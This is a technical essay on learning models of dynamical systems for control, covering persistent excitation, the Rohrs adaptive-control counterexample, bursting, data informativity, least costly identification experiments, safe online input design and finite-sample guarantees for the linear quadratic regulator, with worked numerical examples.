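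The remedy is to add a test signal $r_t$ that doesn't depend on the state, so that $u_t=-0.7x_t+r_t$. Suppose $x=0.5$ and $r=0.1$. The input is then $-0.25$ and the next state is 0.35, while the wrong model predicts 0.30. Without the test signal the next state would have been 0.25, so the extra input of 0.1 raised it by 0.1, which gives $b=1$ and $a=1.2$. Switching between two feedback gains also works, because each gain supplies its own equation for $a$ and $b$.

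When the system is noisy, a larger test signal gives an accurate estimate of $b$ in fewer steps but makes the state vary more. If the random disturbances have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the test signal is white noise of standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the standard error of $b$ after $N$ steps is roughly $\sigma/(\sigma_r\sqrt N)$. A test signal a tenth as large as the disturbances raises the variance of the state by only 1%, but needs 40,000 steps to bring the standard error down to 0.05. A test signal as large as the disturbances needs 400 steps and doubles the variance.

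### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers keep all signals bounded even when the system's parameters are not known in advance. The proofs hold without informative data, but only if the equations have the right form, including a known relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between the input and the output.

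Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when the form is slightly wrong. Written as differential equations, their system is

$$\dot y=-y+2v,\qquad \ddot v+30\,\dot v+229\,v=229\,u.$$

The designer assumes that $v$ equals $u$. In reality $v$ follows $u$ with a lag of about 0.13 seconds, which is short compared with the one-second response of $y$. The controller should make the output behave like a reference model, $\dot y_m=-3y_m+3r$, where $r$ is the command. It applies

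$$u=k_r\,r+k_y\,z,$$

where $z$ is the measured output, including any disturbance. It changes each gain at a rate equal to the error $z-y_m$ times the signal that the gain multiplies, with the sign that should reduce the error. Under the designer's assumption, $k_r=1.5$ and $k_y=-1$ match the reference model exactly, and any negative $k_y$ gives a stable loop. The real system, with its small lag, becomes unstable once a fixed $k_y$ falls below about $-17$.

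Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at $k_r=1.14$ and $k_y=-0.65$, which are safe values, and tried several inputs:

| Command $r$ | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
| $0.3+2\sin 8t$ | none | no instability seen |
| $2$ | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| $2$ | $0.5\sin 8t$ | slow drift, then unstable |
| $0$ | $3$ (constant) | slow drift, then unstable |

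At 16.1 radians per second, the neglected lag and the slower response that the designer modelled together delay the output by half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign and adds to the error it should cancel. The modelled response alone could not delay the output by more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency.

The slow drift is more troubling because it happens at any frequency. With a constant command of 2, the output stays on target whenever $k_r+k_y=0.5$. The ideal gains satisfy this equation, but so do $k_r=20.5$ and $k_y=-20$, which make the loop unstable. The constant command has order 1, so it fixes one combination of the two gains and leaves the other free. The disturbance then moves the free combination. A sine wave in the measured output also appears in the error, and the product of the two averages half the squared amplitude, which is never negative. This pushes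 $k_y$ steadily down, while $k_r$ rises to keep the average output near the target, so the output looks settled until the loop goes unstable.

In the last run in the table, the command is zero, so the error is $z$ itself, and once the fast dynamics have settled, $z=3/(1-2k_y)$. A stronger gain shrinks this error but never removes it, so $k_y$ keeps falling at the rate $z^2$. By this calculation, it passes $-17$ after roughly 800 seconds. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted that feedback systems with fixed parameters don't show this slow instability.

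An earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. But the 1985 version accepted them where other means could guarantee stable control, such as switching to a known stable backup controller.

In a reply printed after the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström blamed the constant command, because two gains that adapt to a signal of order 1 can end up anywhere along a curve. A sine wave with a low enough frequency and a large enough amplitude would determine both gains. Åström summarised the remedy as "don't fit a model to bad data": if the designer can't choose the command, the controller can monitor the excitation and either add a test signal or switch adaptation off.

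This explains the drift well, but persistent excitation alone would not have prevented every failure. The command in the first run, a constant plus a sine wave, has order 3, which is more than enough for two gains, but its energy lies at a frequency where the designer's model is wrong. The excitation therefore has to be strong at frequencies where the model's form is right, and the designer has to assume which frequencies those are rather than learn them from the data. Rohrs and colleagues also pointed out that an exciting input guarantees stability only up to some amount of modelling error, which may be extremely small.

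### Bursting

Engineers also saw adaptive systems run quietly for a long time, break into violent oscillation, and then settle down again. Brian Anderson explained these bursts in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). While the controller holds the output steady, the regressors hardly vary, and small disturbances move the parameter estimates in directions that the data no longer constrain. Eventually the estimates produce a controller that destabilises the system. The resulting oscillation provides much more informative data, so the estimates recover and the output becomes quiet until the next burst. Anderson's remedy was to feed in signals with many frequencies.

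Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a small example of a system that is on target while its model is wrong. The true process is $y_{t+1}=1.5\,y_t+c+u_t$, but the estimator assumes $y_{t+1}=\theta y_t+u_t$, which omits the constant $c$. The controller aims for $y=1$ by applying $u_t=1-\hat\theta y_t$. When the output rests at 1, the effects of $c$ and $y$ are indistinguishable in the data, so the estimator settles on $\hat\theta=1.5+c$.

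With $c=0.9$ the estimate is 2.4, and the output is still exactly right. But the real loop multiplies each small deviation by about $-0.9$, so it is close to instability. If $c$ exceeds about 0.95, with the adaptation settings Åström used, small deviations from the resting point grow. During large swings the constant matters less than the $1.5y$ term, so the estimate moves back towards 1.5, which damps the swings. Once the output is steady, the estimate climbs again.

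Bursts can have causes other than poor excitation. Åström also obtained them from a simple linear system whose coefficient fluctuates at random, as it would if the adaptation law passed sensor noise into it. The output stays small most of the time but has a fat-tailed distribution, and with strong enough fluctuations its variance is infinite. An average over a quiet period is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a large excursion.

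A long, uneventful record is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller is safe, because the controller that produced the record may not be the one running later. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) makes the related point that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change of controller recommended by the adaptation algorithm can itself cause instability. The switch from $u=-0.7x$ to $u=-0.1x$ is an example.

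### Adaptation laws that limit or stop updating

Control theorists responded by changing the adaptation laws. A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is small enough to be caused by disturbances alone. Projection keeps the parameters inside a set the designer chose beforehand. Leakage continually pulls the parameters towards a prior guess.

Leakage would have stopped the drift in the last of the Rohrs runs. If $k_y$ also decays towards zero at 1% per second, the two effects balance when

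$$\frac{9}{(1-2k_y)^2}=0.01\,|k_y|,$$

which happens near $k_y=-5.8$, well short of $-17$. Projection onto the range from $-10$ to 0 would also have worked.

Each of these remedies adds prior knowledge where the data are uninformative. A dead zone needs a bound on the disturbances, and projection needs a set of parameters known to be safe. Leakage needs a reasonable prior guess, and during quiet periods it slowly pulls the parameter estimates away from correct values, which can itself cause bursts. If the bound or the set is wrong, the guarantee fails in the same way as the guarantees of the 1970s did.

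It took much longer to establish how much modelling error such a controller tolerates. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, notes that practically useful stability margins remained an open problem long after the foundational work of the early 1980s. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a smooth form of projection for robustness to unmodelled dynamics, in linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. Adaptive control had meanwhile become common in practice, and a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes it as widely used in industry.

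### When a record can replace the model

Engineers can also use persistent excitation to determine, before an experiment, whether a finite record will be informative enough. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) proved what control theorists now call the fundamental lemma. Each run of $L$ consecutive inputs in the record forms a column of a Hankel matrix, and the input is persistently exciting of order $L$ if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent.

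The lemma applies to noise-free linear systems with $n$ states that are controllable, meaning that the inputs can steer the state anywhere. If the input is persistently exciting of order $L+n$, then every trajectory of length $L$ that the system can produce is a weighted sum of the length-$L$ windows in the record. Willems and colleagues drew attention to the extra $n$, which is surprising because the window length alone would suggest that order $L$ is enough.

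If the record includes the full state, an input that is persistently exciting of order $n+1$ is enough to predict single transitions. With $m$ inputs this takes at least $nm+n+m$ time steps, which is three for the system $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$. Starting from $x=1$, the inputs 0, 1, 0 produce the states 1.2, 2.44 and 2.928. To predict what $u=-0.1x$ does at $x=1$, we can add 1.12 times the first transition to $-0.1$ times the second. The combined starting state is $1.12-0.12=1$ and the combined input is $-0.1$. The combined next state is $1.344-0.244=1.1$, which gives the correct growth factor without estimating the system's coefficients.

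The lemma requires noise-free data because disturbances act as a second, unrecorded input. If random disturbances move the state while $u=-0.7x$, the input is as irregular as the disturbances and passes the Hankel test at every order, but the regressors still lie on a single line.

### Stabilising a system without identifying it

An engineer may be able to stabilise a system without enough data to identify it. In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) asked which data suffice for which purposes. The data identify the system if no other system is consistent with them, which for a linear system requires the matrix of recorded states and inputs to have rank $n+m$. They suffice for stabilisation if a single controller stabilises every system consistent with them. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* treats stabilisation as a robust control problem,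 with the data defining the set of systems the controller must handle.

The log with $u=-0.7x$ fails the identification test, since the rank is 1 and it would have to be 2. It passes the stabilisation test. The remaining systems all satisfy $a=0.5+0.7b$, so a controller $u=-kx$ multiplies the state by

$$a-kb=0.5+b\,(0.7-k).$$

For $k=0.7$ this equals 0.5 whatever $b$ is. For any other $k$, some value of $b$ makes the loop unstable. So the only linear controller we can certify from the log is the one that produced it.

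Prior knowledge allows a wider choice of gains. If we know from physics that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, every gain $k$ from about 0.37 to 1.7 keeps the factor between $-1$ and 1 for all remaining systems. The gentler controller with $k=0.1$ still fails.

A controller can be certified even if it was not running during the experiment. Suppose a system with two states moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,1)$ and then to $(-0.25,1)$, with an input of $-1$ both times. These two transitions are too few to identify a system with two states and one input. But the rule $u=-x_1-0.5x_2$ reproduces both inputs, so every system consistent with the data behaves identically under it, and the state decays by about 13% per step on average. In the noise-free case without prior knowledge, a linear controller can be certified only if the state–input pairs it produces are weighted sums of recorded pairs. This condition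 is similar to coverage for a table of transitions, except that linearity allows a few recorded pairs to cover infinitely many others.

Finding the controller with the lowest quadratic cost, a standard problem called linear quadratic regulation, requires more information. Van Waarde and colleagues show that it requires essentially the same data as identification. Showing that one gain has a lower cost than all others means predicting how the others would perform, and those predictions depend on $b$. Their results assume exact measurements, so they describe which directions the data must contain, but not how much data an engineer needs when there is noise.

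### What an experiment can never reveal

Some systems have parts that no input can reveal. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) describes which systems of the form $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ cannot be told apart by one experiment, consisting of a starting state $x_0$ and an input $u$. Whatever the input, the state stays in the visible subspace, which is the span of $x_0$, the columns of $B$, and all the vectors obtained by repeatedly multiplying these by $A$.

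If the input is rich enough, all systems consistent with the experiment have the same $B$ and behave identically inside the visible subspace, but they can differ arbitrarily outside it. For $n$ states and a visible subspace of dimension $k$, exactly $n(n-k)$ parameters remain undetermined.

A simple example is a machine with two moving parts, each described by one state. The motor drives the first part, and nothing in the experiment moves the second, which starts at rest. Here $n=2$ and $k=1$, so the data leave two numbers undetermined: the second part's effect on the first, and the rate at which the second part's own motion would die away or grow. A fitting algorithm will still return values for both, often without any sign that other values fit equally well. If someone later bumps the second part, the data don't support a safety claim based on that model. No motor signal can fix this, but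 a second experiment that starts with the second part in motion can, so the design should cover starting states as well as inputs.

The engineer doesn't know the system in advance, so it would help to have an input that works for every plausible one. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2026) calls an input universal if it produces sufficiently informative data from every system that agrees with the prior knowledge, whatever the starting state. It considers open sets of candidates, in which any small enough change to a candidate gives another candidate. If such a set contains even one uncontrollable system, no universal input for exact identification exists. If all candidates are controllable and there is only one input channel, the universal inputs are exactly those that are persistently exciting of order $n+1$.

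With several channels, prior knowledge can shorten the experiment. Shakouri and colleagues give an example with one state and two inputs, where a suitable restriction on the coefficients makes a four-step input universal, while a persistently exciting input needs at least five steps. They also construct inputs that stay at zero for much of the experiment, which is useful in clinical or aerospace settings, where constant excitation may be unsafe. These shorter or gentler experiments can be trusted only if the restriction that permits them holds.

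Noise limits how precisely even a universal input can identify a system. When disturbances are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, exact identification is possible only if the candidate systems are separated by some minimum distance, so that the remaining error cannot make one look like another. Physical coefficients usually vary continuously, so the realistic goal is to bring every remaining candidate within a chosen distance of the estimate or, for random noise, to bound the error after a finite number of samples.

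## Industrial plants: experiments designed for the controller that will use the model

How close a model has to be to the real system depends on what the model is for. Identification for control means building a model, and designing its experiment, for the controller that will use it. Much of this work comes from process plants, which make products such as chemicals around the clock. Every test signal in these plants makes some of the product worse. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) cites a common estimate that model development accounts for 75% of the cost of an advanced control project, so engineers have good reason to model only what the controller needs.

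### Which errors matter under feedback

Control engineers write $100/(s+1)$ for a plant that follows $\dot y=-y+100u$. Suppose it is modeled as $100/s$, which means $\dot y=100u$. If the input $u$ stays at 1, the plant's output settles at 100, while the model's output rises by 100 every second without limit. Anyone comparing these two responses would reject the model.

Unit feedback closes the loop by making the input the command minus the output, $u=r-y$. The equations become $\dot y=-101y+100r$ and $\dot y=-100y+100r$. Both outputs settle with a time constant of about 0.01 seconds, and their final values differ by 1%. Gevers uses this pair, with a general feedback gain, to argue that a model's quality depends as much on the controller as on the mismatch with the plant.

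Conversely, two systems can respond almost identically to the same input but behave very differently under feedback. The system $100/\big((s+1)(0.025s+1)^2\big)$ is the first plant with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. With a constant input of 1, its output also settles at 100, only about a twentieth of a second later. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for control software, adds noise to the step response and notes that one could hardly tell the two systems apart from such data. Under unit feedback, the first system is stable, but the second oscillates about seven times a second, with swings that double roughly every half second. The example comes from *Robust Performance*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*.

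Comparing the systems one frequency at a time explains both results. The table gives each system's error relative to $100/(s+1)$.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Error of $100/s$ | Error of $100/\big((s+1)(0.025s+1)^2\big)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 41 | 2.4% | 112% |

At low frequencies, the feedback is so strong that the output follows the command almost regardless of the plant's gain, so even a tenfold error in that gain does little harm. At 41 radians per second, the system with extra lags delays its output by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforces errors instead of correcting them, as in the first Rohrs run. The system still amplifies signals by a factor of 1.19 at that frequency, so the oscillation grows.

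Åström and Murray derive a limit on the model's relative error at each frequency: $1/|T|$, where $T$ is the closed-loop response that the model predicts. The real loop is guaranteed to be stable if the model error is itself stable and stays below this limit at every frequency. For unit feedback on $100/(s+1)$, the limit is 101% at 1 radian per second and 109% at 41, and the error from the extra lags exceeds only the second. For a car's cruise controller, Åström and Murray calculate that the model could be wrong by almost 87% even at the most sensitive frequency. Accuracy usually matters most around the crossover frequency, where the loop stops amplifying signals. Plants with many resonances are an exception, because they can also respond strongly at higher frequencies.

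The limit also depends on the controller. JuliaControl finds that with a feedback gain of 0.2 instead of 1, the system with extra lags is stable with a comfortable margin. The simple model predicts stability at any positive gain, but the system with extra lags becomes unstable above a gain of about 0.84. Slow step tests that cannot detect the lags may therefore be good enough for a low-gain controller, but at high gain they may produce a model that predicts stability when the real system is unstable.

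Control theorists measure this kind of similarity with the ν-gap, which lies between 0 and 1. A controller that stabilises a model with margin $m$ also stabilises every system whose ν-gap from the model is less than $m$. Unit feedback on $100/(s+1)$ has a margin of 0.71. The gap from $100/(s+1)$ to $100/s$ is 0.01, well below the margin, but the gap to the system with extra lags is 0.89, above it.

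### From control-oriented models to uncertainty sets

Until the late 1980s, engineers usually fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were the plant. Around 1990, researchers began to ask which errors in a simple model would spoil the controller. Let $G_0$ be the plant, $\hat G$ the model and $C$ the new controller. The real closed-loop response differs from the designed one by

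$$\frac{(G_0-\hat G)\,C}{(1+G_0C)(1+\hat GC)}.$$

Where feedback is strong, the denominator is large and model errors hardly matter. Running the test with $C$ in place gives the errors much of this weighting automatically, because the feedback shapes the signals in the data. But engineers need a model to design $C$, so they collect data under the current controller, refit the model, redesign the controller and repeat. Gevers (2001), in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design*, says that the model must be very accurate around crossover, while its steady-state error "can be huge".

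Industry took up these iterations within months. Process engineers disliked switching a controller off for a test, and their computers were already receiving thousands of measurements from controlled plants. Most of the improvement tended to come after the first round. But the iterations do not generally reach the best controller that the model class allows, and Gevers warns that they may not converge to a stable loop.

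They also treated a noisy estimate as if it were exact. In the second half of the 1990s, researchers therefore turned from the single best model to the uncertainty set, which contains every model that is plausible given the data. A robust controller has to stabilise every model in the set and perform acceptably on the worst of them. Since the experiment determines the set's shape, engineers can try to design the experiment so that the set is narrow in the directions that matter for control. When Gevers wrote in 2005, researchers still had not agreed on how to define a control-oriented set. One proposed measure was the largest ν-gap between the model and any member of the set.

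Gevers illustrates the idea with the system

$$y_t=1.4\,y_{t-1}-0.45\,y_{t-2}+u_{t-1}+0.25\,u_{t-2}+e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is noise. Feedback $u_t=r_t-Cy_t$ keeps it stable for gains $C$ up to 2.2. The engineer doesn't know this and wants the highest gain that stabilises every model in a 95% confidence set. Gevers simulated two tests 100 times each, with 1,000 samples per run and the same output variance. White noise without feedback certified a gain of 1.36 on average. A test with a feedback gain of 1 certified 2.04.

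Both tests used the correct form of model, so the difference comes from the experiments. But the feedback suppressed the test signal's effect on the output, which allowed an input with more than 18 times the variance. The comparison is fair if only product quality matters, but less fair if valve movement should also be limited. Rivera (2014) similarly recommends closed-loop tests for keeping a plant within its operating limits, but cautions that they do not necessarily offer "something for nothing".

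### The cheapest test that is good enough

Classical flight-test designs minimized some summary of the error within a limit on the input. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, instead fix the accuracy that the new controller needs and look for the test that disturbs production least.

The plant $G_0$ already runs under a controller $C_{\text{id}}$ that holds it at a constant target. The engineer adds a test signal $r$ to the input. With $S=1/(1+G_0C_{\text{id}})$, this disturbs the input by $Sr$ and the product by $G_0Sr$. Let $\Phi(\omega)$ be the power spectrum of $r$, which describes how its power is spread over frequencies. The cost of the test is

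$$J=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\big(\alpha_y|G_0S|^2+\alpha_u|S|^2\big)\,\Phi(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where the weights $\alpha_y$ and $\alpha_u$ reflect how much the engineer minds disturbances to the product and to the input. After $N$ samples, the estimate $\hat\theta$ has a covariance matrix $P$ with

$$P^{-1}=N\left(A+\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}F(\omega)F(\omega)^*\,\Phi(\omega)\,d\omega\right).$$

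Here $A$ is the information that the plant's own random disturbances supply, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $F$ measures how sensitive the response is to each parameter. The engineer chooses $\chi$ to set the probability that the true parameters lie in the ellipsoid $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top P^{-1}(\theta-\hat\theta)<\chi$. The engineer then minimises $J$ while requiring the controller computed from $\hat\theta$ to meet its specification for every model in the ellipsoid, for example a limit on how strongly disturbances reach the product at each frequency.

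Optimising the signal directly would be awkward, because a signal $r$ and its opposite $-r$ are equally informative but average to zero. Optimising the power spectrum $\Phi$ avoids this problem, because $J$ and $P^{-1}$ both depend linearly on $\Phi$, apart from the constant $A$.

The remaining condition must hold for every model in the ellipsoid, and there are infinitely many. The ellipsoid is defined by a quadratic inequality in $\theta$, and so is the specification at any one frequency. A standard result, the S-procedure, therefore turns "every $\theta$ in the ellipsoid meets the specification" into one matrix inequality with extra unknown multipliers. This inequality is linear in the multipliers and in $P^{-1}$, and therefore in $\Phi$, so if two spectra satisfy it, any mixture of them does too. The whole problem is then convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a design that is only locally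 best. Bombois and colleagues describe the spectrum by a short list of autocorrelations and check the specification on a grid of frequencies, which keeps the problem to a manageable size.

Sometimes the plant needs no test signal. In the earlier example with $u_t=-0.7x_t$, random disturbances could not separate the two coefficients, but they would have been enough if the controller had also used the previous state. Bombois and colleagues give general conditions for this. Normal operating records are informative if the controller is complex enough and the engineer knows the exact order of the plant's equations and can collect records for long enough.

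Their numerical example is a simulated plant with six unknown coefficients. The design calculation required 4,901 samples of normal operation if no test signal was added. They simulated a record of that length, fitted a model and designed a controller from it. The controller met the specification for every model in the ellipsoid, though the worst model just reached the limit at low frequencies. For shorter tests, of 500 to 4,500 samples, they compared the optimised signal with white noise strong enough to meet the same condition. At every length, the cost of the optimised signal was between a third and a half that of the white noise.

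### The best test depends on the unknown plant

The formulas for $J$ and $P^{-1}$ contain the plant's true parameters, and the condition on the ellipsoid contains an estimate that is available only after the test. So the best test depends on the unknown plant, as it did for the F-18. Gevers considers this common to all experiment design.

The simplest way to choose a test length when the true plant is unknown is to use an earlier estimate in its place, as Bombois and colleagues did to get 4,901 samples. They also tried a more cautious method, drawing 46 plausible plants at random from the uncertainty left by an earlier test, computing the required length for each and taking the longest, which was 5,897 samples. By their formula, 46 draws give 90% confidence that this length is enough for at least 95% of plausible plants, though they quote a weaker 80% for both figures. Protecting against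 a poor initial estimate therefore made the test about 20% longer in this example. To choose a spectrum instead of a length, they solve a single problem that requires the specification to hold for many sampled plants at once.

The engineer can also work in stages, running a short, crude test, using the result to design a better one, and repeating. Gevers reports significant savings from a two-stage version on two benchmark problems, a process plant and a flexible mechanical structure, but in 2005 it was still unclear how well such schemes tolerate errors in the first model. Algorithms with finite-time proofs now exist for linear systems.

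A bad initial guess mostly wastes time or product. It needn't lead to a false guarantee, because the engineer can compute a new ellipsoid from the test data and check the specification again. If the check fails, the test was too short or too weak, and the plant keeps its old controller for now. Extending the test until the check passes weakens the stated confidence somewhat, because each attempt produces another ellipsoid that might not contain the true parameters.

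### Plants outside the model class

The check after the test gives no such protection if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the plant is the one with two extra lags, and an engineer fits a first-order model $k/(s+a)$ using a single sine wave at 1 radian per second. One sine wave is enough to determine the model's two parameters, and $95.3/(s+0.905)$ reproduces the plant's response to it exactly, so more data shrinks the ellipsoid around those values. Every model in the ellipsoid is stable under unit feedback, so the procedure certifies the controller with growing confidence even though the real loop is unstable.

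Testing the plant with a sine wave at 41 radians per second would expose the mistake. The plant delays the wave by half a cycle, and no stable first-order model with positive gain delays a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle. The test signal therefore needs power at the frequencies where the new controller will act, even if the assumed model could be estimated with less effort at other frequencies. Raising the feedback gain in small steps and running a new test at each one would also reveal the extra lags before the loop became unstable.

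Bombois and colleagues assume throughout that the true plant belongs to the model class, as do most of the designs that Gevers reviews. He calls the case where it doesn't "a real challenge". He advises exciting only the parts of the plant's behaviour that the controller needs, so that fitting irrelevant behaviour doesn't make a simple model less accurate where it matters. This is good advice for choosing the model, but a certificate also has to account for what the model leaves out. One method fits a full-order model as a check and uses it to estimate the simple model's systematic error, but it still assumes that the plant belongs to the full-order model class.

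### Choosing inputs while the plant runs

Least costly designs separate testing from normal operation, which *Experiment Design* (Forgione, 2013) lists as a limitation. They also limit the average disturbance, whereas a safety claim usually concerns the worst moment of a test. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) addresses both problems with a controller that gathers data while performing its task and keeping the output within a limit.

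They assume a stable linear plant whose output is a weighted sum of the last $n$ inputs plus Gaussian noise. The weights $\mu$ are unknown, but the engineer supplies a Gaussian prior for them. At every step, the controller plans a sequence of inputs that minimises the control cost minus a reward for informative data. It applies the first input, takes a measurement and plans again. If $\varphi$ is the list of the last $n$ inputs at some step of the plan, the plan has to satisfy

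$$|\nu^\top\varphi|\le \bar y\quad\text{for every }\nu\in\mathcal C_t,$$

where $\bar y$ is the output limit and $\mathcal C_t$ is the current ellipsoid of plausible weights. Each plan must also end in a region from which a precomputed control rule can keep the plant within its limits.

Consider a model with a single weight $\mu$, whose output $\mu u$ must not exceed 1. If $\mu$ could be anything from 0 to 10, the largest safe input is 0.1. Once the data have narrowed $\mu$ to between 1 and 2, the controller can use inputs up to 0.5, which are far more informative. Learning is therefore slow at first and speeds up later.

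The ellipsoids must meet two competing requirements. Each must lie inside the previous one, so that an update never rules out a plan that was previously safe. With high probability, the true weights must also lie in all of them. Liu and Khosravi replace the old ellipsoid only when a new one that contains the true weights with the required probability fits inside it. The permitted failure probabilities of all the updates add up to at most $\delta$, so the true weights lie in every ellipsoid with probability at least $1-\delta$, however long the plant runs.

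According to Liu and Khosravi, earlier methods often needed a known safe input, a stabilising controller or a set of safe trajectories. Their method needs no informative data at the start, but it assumes that the plant is stable, and this assumption replaces some of what the earlier methods required. In a stable plant with a finite memory, setting the input to zero brings the output back to zero apart from noise, so the controller always has a safe fallback, which it would not have in an unstable reactor.

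The guarantee also depends on the prior. The probability $1-\delta$ is an average over plants drawn from that prior, unlike a 95% confidence level, which holds for whichever plant is actually there. Each ellipsoid lies inside the previous one, so if the true weights lie outside the first, no later ellipsoid can include them. A plant engineer who initially underestimates the possible gain could therefore keep receiving incorrect safety certificates. The limit applies to the output without measurement noise, and the guarantee ignores any effect of inputs older than the last $n$.

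### What neural models still lack

Most of these calculations depend on linear models with relatively few parameters. A neural network can have millions of weights, and many different settings give identical predictions, so an ellipsoid around one setting is a poor guide to which behaviours the data have ruled out. A nonlinear plant also has no single frequency response, because its response can change with signal size and operating point. An engineer can still test a neural model near the planned controller's operating conditions, but no longer has the convex calculation that linked the test to a guarantee.

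*Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys classical and neural methods and concludes that the weak point of learned models is the lack of provable guarantees on the properties needed for control design. When a controller based on a black-box model fails, the cause is often unclear, and engineers resort to trial and error. The survey lists experiment design among the open problems.

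Its main proposal is to build known physics into the model. For example, a passive mechanical device cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. Engineers can choose a network that satisfies this law by construction, impose the law as a strict constraint during training, or add a penalty for breaking it. Sivaranjani and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with physical structure predicted at least as well as ordinary ones from fewer samples. Only the first two options can guarantee the property, since a network trained with a penalty may still break the law where there were no data. The guarantee extends from the model to the plant only if the plant obeys the same law and the model's remaining errors are small enough for the controller.

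Safe online exploration with neural models also relies on strong assumptions. Liu and Khosravi describe one earlier method that gathers data safely with a pretrained recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. The method assumes that the network's internal dynamics are known and its memory is fully accessible, and it requires a suitable safe region in advance. A safety claim about a learned world model would most need to cover errors in those internal dynamics.

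## Linear systems with unknown dynamics: from a finite experiment to a guaranteed controller

The ellipsoids that process engineers compute after a test are approximate. They become more accurate as the test gets longer, but the formulas don't show how long the test must be. For linear systems, researchers have since proved error bounds that hold after a specific number of trials and used them to derive guarantees for the finished controller.

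### The linear quadratic regulator

The system has $n$ states and $p$ inputs and follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance. Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. The designer uses $Q$ to price distance from the target, which is the zero state, and $R$ to price control effort, such as fuel. The linear quadratic regulator is the controller with the lowest average cost in the long run. If the designer knows $A$ and $B$, a standard equation gives it in the form $u_t=Kx_t$.

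If $A$ and $B$ are unknown, the designer can estimate them and compute $K$ as if the estimates were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. With little data, the resulting controller may not stabilise the real system. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proposes Coarse-ID control, which also estimates how large the model's errors could be and designs a controller that tolerates errors of that size.

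### Bounding the model's error

The engineer runs $N$ separate trials. Each starts from the zero state and lasts $T$ steps, with every input drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$. Because the inputs don't depend on the state, they avoid the problem with $u=-0.7x$, where the log was not enough to separate the two coefficients. The engineer then uses least squares to find the $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ with the smallest total squared one-step prediction error.

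Transitions within a trial depend on each other, since a disturbance at one step also moves the state at later steps. To avoid this difficulty, the proof uses only the last transition of each trial. If the disturbances are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and $N$ is at least $8(n+p)+16\log(4/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat A-A\|\le r\,\sigma_w/\sqrt\lambda\quad\text{and}\quad\|\hat B-B\|\le r\,\sigma_w/\sigma_u,\quad\text{where}\quad r^2=256\,(n+2p)\log(36/\delta)/N.$$

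The norm of an error matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. $\lambda$ is the variance of the state at the end of a trial in the direction where the state varies least. Running four times as many trials halves both bounds.

Both inputs and disturbances count towards $\lambda$. In the earlier machine with two moving parts, no motor signal could reveal how the second part moves, but the disturbances here would, because the theorem assumes that they act on every state.

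These bounds are very loose. With three states, three inputs, $\sigma_u=\sigma_w$ and 95% confidence, guaranteeing $\hat B$ to within 0.1 takes about 1.5 million trials. Dean and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the recorded data. Let $z_\ell$ stack the state and input before the last transition of trial $\ell$, and let $E=[\hat A-A\;\;\hat B-B]$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$

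$$E^\top E\preceq\sigma_w^2\Big(\sqrt{n+p}+\sqrt n+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)^2\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^N z_\ell z_\ell^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the same example, this bound needs only about 4,400 trials. It is infinite in any direction that the trials never excited.

Both bounds discard most of the data, so Dean and colleagues use a bootstrap in their experiments. They simulate the whole set of trials 2,000 times in the fitted model, refit a model each time, and take the 95th percentile of the distances between the refitted models and the original fit. On a three-state test system, these error estimates were about twice the true errors. Because the bootstrap is an approximation, Dean and colleagues point to the proven bounds for mission-critical systems.

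### A controller for every system within the bound

Suppose a system with one state has estimates $\hat a=1.2$ and $\hat b=1$, each off by at most 0.2. Under the controller $u=-kx$, the model multiplies the state by $1.2-k$ at each step. The real factor differs from this by at most $0.2+0.2k$, so the controller stabilises every plausible system if

$$|1.2-k|+0.2+0.2k<1,$$

which holds for gains between 0.5 and about 1.67. If each estimate could be off by 0.5, no gain would pass, and the engineer would have to gather more data.

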